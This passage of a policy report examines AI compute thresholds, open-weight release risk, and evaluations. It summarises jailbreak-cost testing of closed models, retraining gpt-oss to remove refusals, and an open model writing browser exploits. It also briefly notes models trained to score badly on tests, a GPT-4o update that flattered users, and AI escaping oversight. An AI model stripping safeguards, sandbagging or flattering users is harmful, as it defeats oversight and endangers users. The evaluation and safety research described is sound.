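Two open-weight models from 2026 fall on either side of the European threshold. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the K2-Horizon models in November. The largest has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, a little over a fifth of Inkling's total. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares this model with Inkling and three other open-weight models. K2-Horizon came first or second on most tests of coding and of agentic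 work, in which a model uses tools to complete a task. Its main weakness was expert-level science. K2-Horizon benefited from four more months of progress in methods, which a compute threshold doesn't adjust for.

The formula also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU Act's recitals count as training compute. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the model that writes it. K2-Horizon would reach the 10^25 threshold only if the models that wrote its synthetic data had about 380 billion active parameters on average, so it is probably still below the threshold.

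DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, V4-Pro, is closer to the European threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which puts estimated pre-training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The estimate excludes later training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic work, then trained a single model to imitate them. If this used more than about 3% of the pre-training compute, the model is above the threshold under a rule that counts all training but not under one that counts only pre-training.

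| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Depends on what counts |
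| Inkling (2026) | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| K2-Horizon, largest (2026) | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | Probably not |

None of these models comes close to the American threshold of 10^26. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as very near the frontier at release. On one test of agentic office work, it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot did not disclose the training data at launch, so outsiders can only estimate a range for the model's training compute. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3's active parameter count at 104 billion. At that size, pre-training would pass 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot reported for the model's predecessor in *Kimi K2* (2025). It would pass 10^26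 only after 160 trillion, more than three times Inkling's token count.

If K3 had as many training tokens as Inkling, its pre-training took about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. K3 would then meet California's definition of a frontier model only if its later training used more than two and a half times that amount. That is possible, but it seems more likely that K3, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, fell outside the definition.

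### How many models the thresholds catch

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that month that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). They also considered a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Under that threshold, the median forecast is stable at 14 to 16 models a year.

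Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP agrees with Kumar and Manning's starting point. The list has 33 models, and Epoch names 22 others that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the true number in December 2026 is surely higher. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give nearly 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range but well above their median.

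Some of the disagreement comes from what each forecast counts. Epoch's forecast includes only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, and leaving out the rest matters more as a threshold falls behind the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but it considered only 156 of them notable. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 did not begin with a new pre-training run. A regulator might count them as two, and would also have to count models that a company had trained but never announced.

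Uncertainty about individual models is a more serious problem. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, the developers published too little, so Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. Models with compute estimated this way also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because the estimates are themselves based on benchmark scores.

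### Capability that the count misses

According to the joint article from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since found several ways to make a model more capable without a larger pre-training run.

In reasoning training, the developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The standard early example is from 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and then the reasoning model o1, which it probably built on GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to o1, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of a competition mathematics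 test rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the added training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

A threshold counts all these operations equally. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 10% on reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, still below the European threshold, even if the model improves as much as OpenAI's did. The threshold may miss fewer such improvements as reasoning training grows. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training becomes most of the total, a rule that counts all training compute will capture it, but will still give equal weight to operations with very different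 effects.

Some of o1's gain came from computation at the time of use, which doesn't count as training. Each token a model writes takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model that writes 50,000 tokens before answering uses 100 times as much computation on the question as one that writes 500. This computation can partly make up for less training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had about a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute, yet with a larger thinking budget it achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks. It still did worse on factual knowledge and on the most difficult agentic tasks. Customers can also buy this kind of computation after release, when the developer has already determined which side of the threshold the model is on.

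Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to copy the capabilities of a large "teacher" model. The teacher processes text, and the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so the student learns faster. The process uses compute to train the teacher, run it, and train the student, but regulatory counts typically include only the last. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and was trained with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

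The EU's wording is better than most because it includes synthetic data generation, but a student model's total probably doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher model. The teacher may belong to a different company. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines Lab began Inkling's post-training with synthetic data from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Pre-training has become more efficient. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. If that rate held from October 2023 to October 2026, the compute needed to reach a given capability halved four times. A model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations, the executive order's threshold, would then have needed only about 6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

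### The case for compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In the chain from compute to capability to risk, they place a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, between compute and capability. More compute reduces loss, and lower loss tends to bring more capability. If, for illustration, each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be about 0.73, and compute would explain only about half of the variation in risk.

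Supporters of compute thresholds argue that other measures are worse than training compute for deciding which models a regulator should look at first. A developer can report its planned compute before training begins, so a regulator can require, for instance, strong protection against theft during training.

Compute is also hard to hide. Cloud companies already bill their customers for chip time, so they could confirm how much a developer used without seeing its data or its model's design. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold will, with the same methods, produce a weaker and presumably less dangerous model, whereas a company can lower its score on a known test without making the model any safer. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that, on optimistic assumptions, renting enough hardware for one final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million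 at 10^26. A threshold at either level therefore exempts students and most small companies.

Heim and Koessler argue that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only modest duties. A model above the threshold would have to be reported and tested, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a contaminant concentration above a set level leads to a full risk assessment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems.

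Using compute thresholds as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that they catch harmless models. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, catching a few harmless models does little harm, and precautions that prove unnecessary can end. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests that would have revealed the danger. The EU can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but California has no remedy.

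The claim that compute is hard to evade also assumes that methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as natural progress, not circumvention. That is fair to the developers, but the rule doesn't cover the model either way. They also recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. For R1-Zero it added about 20%, and their advice is much less suitable in 2026 than it was in 2024.

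One response is to set the threshold lower. Both papers report that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. A regulator would need a threshold between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to catch every model that such changes could raise to the level of a 10^26 model. The European figure is within that range. But the calculation doesn't account for further progress in pre-training, and a lower threshold would catch many more models.

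### Capability tests, relative thresholds and data

Capability tests are closer than training compute to what regulators care about, and a company can run them on the finished model with all its improvements. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why they are difficult to rely on alone. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores, and most dangerous abilities have no standard test, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires rare expertise and involves sensitive information. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one, since a better prompt or a new tool may reveal the ability later. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests that decide whether a rule applies.

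These problems are worst when a test is the only criterion for deciding which models are regulated. A cheap public benchmark could instead be a second check on models below the compute threshold. If one of these models matched the scores of several models above the threshold, its developer would have to run the full tests. The performance comparison in the early draft of California's SB 1047 had a similar purpose. A benchmark rule of this kind would probably have covered K2-Horizon in Europe and Kimi K3 in California. A developer could still lower its model's scores on purpose, but doing so would hurt sales.

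Relative thresholds solve the problem of a growing number of covered models. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could manage, though the number may not stay stable. In Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario, more than 50 notable models in 2030 have over a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Whether a model is covered also depends on what competitors do. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so after its release the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 and a new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have been exempt. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, a new model the size of Grok 3 would also be exempt, even though any danger at that scale would remain. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which the company responsible may keep secret.

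A relative threshold is therefore better at identifying the most advanced models than the dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues suggested two alternatives that target danger more directly. The first is a threshold that falls over time according to a formula based on new models' performance on standard tests, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. This would counter efficiency gains, but only if regulators could agree on how to measure them. The second would regulate only models expected to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe, so the regulated class would narrow as knowledge improved. However, a new model might use less training compute than the safe one and still be riskier because of better data or a new algorithm.

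Data-based criteria suit specialised models, some of which need very little compute. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. But it is hard to verify how much of a training set is biological, and a model trained on mixed data could learn the same things while staying under any percentage cutoff. Models in some fields may also need so little compute that no compute threshold is practical.

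Enforcing a data criterion would require developers to disclose much more than they usually do. The K2-Horizon team published 21.6 terabytes of training data. Inkling is just as downloadable, but Willison found almost nothing of interest in its training data documentation. Without such disclosure, a regulator would have to demand the data or rely on the developer's description of it.

### From capability scores to harm

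Compute and capability correlate most strongly across models that differ enormously in size. A law needs to distinguish between models of similar size, such as one at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another at 1.2 × 10^25, and the correlation may be of little use for that. Similarly, age predicts height very well from birth to eighteen but is almost no help in predicting which of two seventeen-year-olds is taller. For models near a threshold, the quality of the data and of the later training can easily matter more than compute.

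Even a perfect prediction of a model's capability would not be enough to predict harm. Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with an attack. All of these can change while the model stays the same. For example, a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous when hospitals are slow to install updates.

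The largest models have the most users, so they might appear in more incident records even if each use were no riskier. Many of them also run behind their developers' filters and monitoring, which might make them appear in fewer. Comparing incident records across models therefore can't by itself separate the effect of compute from the effects of access and safeguards. To measure how much difference access and safeguards make, researchers have to keep the model the same and change how people can use it.

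## Experiments on open and closed weights

The case for separate rules on open weights depends on the causal claim that, of two equally capable models, the one whose weights anyone can download adds more risk. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require releasing a model's weights in one world, withholding them in an otherwise identical world, and comparing the harm. Comparing today's open models with today's closed ones is a poor substitute because the best closed models are more capable. Researchers have instead tested parts of the claim by measuring what a model can do after somebody removes its safeguards, trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights in the first place, and attacking closed models to see whether their safeguards hold.

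### How release could add or reduce risk

A developer that releases weights can no longer enforce its safeguards, monitor use or undo the release. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can switch off the filters that came with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards. Each modified copy is as easy to share as the original, so one skilled person can disable the safeguards for everybody else. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.

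In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b later reached more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies if testers had found a similar fault.

Open and closed models are less distinct in practice. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers have used such services to override safeguards. The largest open models, meanwhile, need so much hardware that few people can run or retrain them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the direct risk from frontier open models. They add that such attackers could strip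 a model's safeguards and republish it for people with fewer resources. The researchers work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

Openness also has benefits that could reduce risk. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Hospitals and governments can run a model without sending sensitive data to an outside company. More countries and companies can build on advanced AI, so power is less concentrated among a few developers. Nobody has measured most of these benefits well. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to infer those effects from research on open-source software and open science.

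People disagree most about how open weights affect defence. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own network, so they depend less on a few suppliers. But defenders have to guard against every exploit, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also notes that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. It cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The advantage could move to defenders if they become quicker at finding and fixing flaws.

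### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
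5. Assess how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was little evidence that open language models had helped attackers. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for non-consensual intimate images, because open image models had made convincing fakes of real people much easier to produce and the existing defences were weak.

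Both verdicts concerned the models of early 2024, but the one on images still looks right. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, a closely related harm.

The verdict on hacking is out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The model took public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Repeating the six steps with this threat gives a different answer. The threat is not new, because skilled people could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw. But a cheap, fast model weakens the main defence, which is to deliver updates before attackers can finish that work. Browser makers could respond by shortening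 the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it. Researchers produced these exploits, so the main uncertainty is how often criminals do the same.

The framework's main strength is that it compares a release with existing technology, but one difficulty is choosing the baseline. Zhang notes that comparisons are hard to interpret without a shared baseline. A release that looks trivial beside the best closed model can look significant beside the best open one.

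The other difficulty is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, the best open model scores 60, and regulators accept any release that adds no more than 5 points to the best open score. Five releases that add 4 points each would take open models to 80, and all five would pass. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers review each release and also periodically review the cumulative trend.

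### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both marginal and absolute risk to decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They first retrained the model to stop refusing, after which it complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then made it as good as they could at biology and, separately, at hacking.

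The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A retrained gpt-oss that was no better than o3 would therefore also be below that level.

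One biology test comes close to holding capability fixed. It asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI roughly estimates that experts score 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert level. Part of the increase came from extra biology training, but the score of zero showed very little about what the weights could do.

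The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The hacking results were much weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but any improvement on harder puzzles was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, succeeded on any of the five simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a tool would take. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could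 make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

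OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but its researchers openly described the weaknesses of their tests. They retrained only gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the other three models, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses would make it look safer than it was. The retraining data was small and had gaps, the tools were simple, and an attacker might have gained more by restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

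The tests support the decision to release that model at that time, but they are much less reassuring about later models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It could offer the product to the public because it controlled the safeguards. If it had released equally capable weights, anyone could have removed the safeguards, so in this case the boundary between open and closed reflects a real difference in risk.

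### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If developers can't protect safeguards after release, they can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving several biology-related datasets. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the biology scores were about the same, so the reduction had no clear effect.

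More thorough filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, far more than models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated tasks and used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

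That is promising, but the models were far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it finds with a search tool. Casper and colleagues, five of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude from this and similar work that filtering is most durable when it removes a whole scientific field. It has worked less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language.

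Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Moonshot provided the most prominent example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

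Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one version to the next. Moonshot's filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The company deserves some credit for measuring this ability and accepting a lower score, which few developers of open models have any commercial reason to do.

The 81% score also describes the model before anyone has modified it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the two models' similar size that the new one has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot filtered only the later training data, and whatever K3 learned about hacking in its original training is still in the weights. An attacker might then recover the missing 9.5 points more easily than anyone could restore the filtered biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*.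 Retraining the model and testing it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would test this. Outsiders have been able to do so since the weights became public on November 4, but they can't check the 90.5% score unless Moonshot also gives them the unfiltered version.

### Attacks on closed models

Keeping the weights secret helps only if the developer's safeguards work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four closed models in July 2026 and described the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards) into their basic parts, built a program to recombine the parts, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks.

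They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. They measured a model's security by the estimated cost of finding such a jailbreak with their program.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
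| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for every field tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

All four models have closed weights, yet the cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Some successful attacks on Grok used parts that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes. A rule that treats every closed model as safeguarded would treat Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 alike. FAR.AI's researchers argue that everyone's safety depends heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards within an attacker's reach, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

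This complicates the baseline for marginal risk because a developer can repair a closed model after release. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from Grok 4.5 for $24, an open model of similar ability seems to add little risk at first. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known type of attack for which other developers already had a defence. If xAI adopts those defences, Grok will no longer provide this help so cheaply, but copies of the open model will remain available. A comparison made on the day of release may therefore understate how much risk the open model adds later.

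The dollar figures show only how hard it is to find an attack with one program, and FAR.AI deliberately left some known attacks out. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the program did. The tests established that a company can make attacks much more expensive while its weights stay closed, though not that the two strongest models are secure. Nobody has found a way to give an open model comparable protection against a person who can retrain it.

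### The attackers that tests assume

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars and expertise in training models, while FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. A model could be safe from one but not the other, so the two sets of results shouldn't be compared on a single scale.

Zhang proposes that testers describe their imagined attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers register a trial's design before running it. The description would cover six characteristics: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and time. A lone student and a state weapons programme, for example, differ on all six. Describing the attacker in this way would make results easier to compare.

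Even a better description would leave out most of what decides whether an attack happens. Many biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins, because asking volunteers to make a pathogen would be unethical and illegal. A high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could grow anything in a laboratory. Tests also can't show which models attackers prefer, or how many attackers give up because a company might be watching their account. This deterrence could be one of the main advantages of closed models.

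It is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and this matters more when the weights are open. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of a closed model can later add monitoring, restrict access or withdraw the model, whereas a developer of open weights has to make a single release decision under the same uncertainty.

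Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence of safety, since the models had been available for years and people had tried to misuse them. But those models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and their record is a poor guide to what happens when many people can download a model that writes working exploits.

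### The lag between open and closed models

The danger an open release adds depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score designed for comparing models over time. For each open model, he calculated the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score and the day the open model's weights became public.

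| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

In these five cases, the lag at release varied between about two and six months, with no clear trend. After a release, the lag grows until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model on December 3, 2026, when its lag had reached 93 days. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

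Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Leaked questions can inflate scores on public tests, so the private ones may be the better guide. None of these measures includes models that closed developers have not released, and a general score can hide large differences in a particular skill such as hacking.

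A shorter lag between closed and open models weakens the case for restricting open weights in one respect, because each new release adds less to what existing open models can do. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 on December 3, the best open score would have risen by 31 points, from Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 to 368. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model would have been Ergo, at 323, and the increase would have been 45 points. Each company considering an open release can therefore point to its rivals' open models and argue that its own would change little.

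But a shorter lag also makes each open release more dangerous in absolute terms, because it brings the public closer to the most capable models. Defenders also have less time. When a closed model first becomes able to find a kind of software flaw, its developer can give security teams early access and watch for abuse. Once an open model has the same ability, attackers can use it without supervision. At K3.1 Pro's general level of capability, defenders had 64 days between those two events. That may be enough time to update a web browser, but is far too little for hospital equipment or industrial machinery that companies update once a year.

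Regulators who look only at marginal risk would approve more releases as the lag shrinks, while those who look only at absolute capability would approve fewer. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider both. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give each when they conflict.

### Degrees of openness

Developers have more options than fully open or fully closed. They can keep a model for internal use, offer it through a website, let programmers build on it through an API, give the weights to approved researchers, or publish them. They can also publish the training data and code. Licences vary too, and the EU's open-source exemption depends on them. However, a licence does little to prevent determined misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

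Zhang accepts that openness is a spectrum but draws a line at public weights, because a developer who publishes the weights loses control of the model. Publishing the training data and code too makes a model easier to study and reproduce, but it doesn't change who has control after release. For misuse, public weights are therefore a better boundary than the stricter definitions of "open source", which would leave out many models that anyone can download.

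The open-weight category is still very broad. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in 2025 and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule for all open weights would therefore cover many small models that pose almost no risk of catastrophe. The researchers propose tiers in which developers must demonstrate more safety before releasing the weights of more capable models.

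Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, can recover some of the benefits of control. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and online service for less than two weeks before it published the weights. Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an online service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

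GLM 5.3 is also the model that turned Firefox fixes into exploits. The early stages of the release gave security partners time to prepare and Z.AI a chance to change its plans, but they did not reduce what the model could do once the weights were public. Staging is most useful if the developer is willing to stop at an intermediate step, for example by giving weights only to approved users.

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from modified copies. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model, but they should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone one. The framework sets lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones because developers lose control over who uses an open model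 and how. Z.AI would gain commercially from looser limits, so its support for stricter ones is more persuasive than a closed rival's would be.

The framework is more favourable to openness on loss of control, meaning cases in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their list because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This conclusion suits Z.AI's interest, which is a reason to examine it more carefully.

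There are plausible arguments for and against the view that open release makes loss of control worse. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open model, some users will run it without monitoring, and fine-tuning can weaken the training that made it behave well. But independent researchers can examine open weights for hidden aims, and a misaligned model inside a leading company might have access to more computing power and more sensitive systems than a downloaded copy would. The experiments on gpt-oss, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the four closed models all concerned people who wanted to cause harm, so they provide almost no evidence for either side. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control to the framework if evidence appears that open release makes it worse. Until somebody runs the relevant tests, the lack of such evidence is more a reason for uncertainty than for reassurance.

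## Comparisons of one model in different systems

A developer can put the same weights behind a filter, connect them to tools, or give a vetted customer access without the filter. Comparing the results helps show how much of the danger comes from the weights and how much from everything around them. Evaluators must first decide which parts belong to the model, and official definitions are little help with that.

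### Where the model ends

For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched three academic databases for discussions of how to define "AI model" and "AI system". They screened 896 papers, kept 37, and also read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

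Most official definitions, including the EU's, are based on those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings. A separate part, the "operational logic", turned inputs into recommendations, predictions or decisions. In a self-driving car, the model might represent where a cyclist is heading, and the operational logic would decide to brake.

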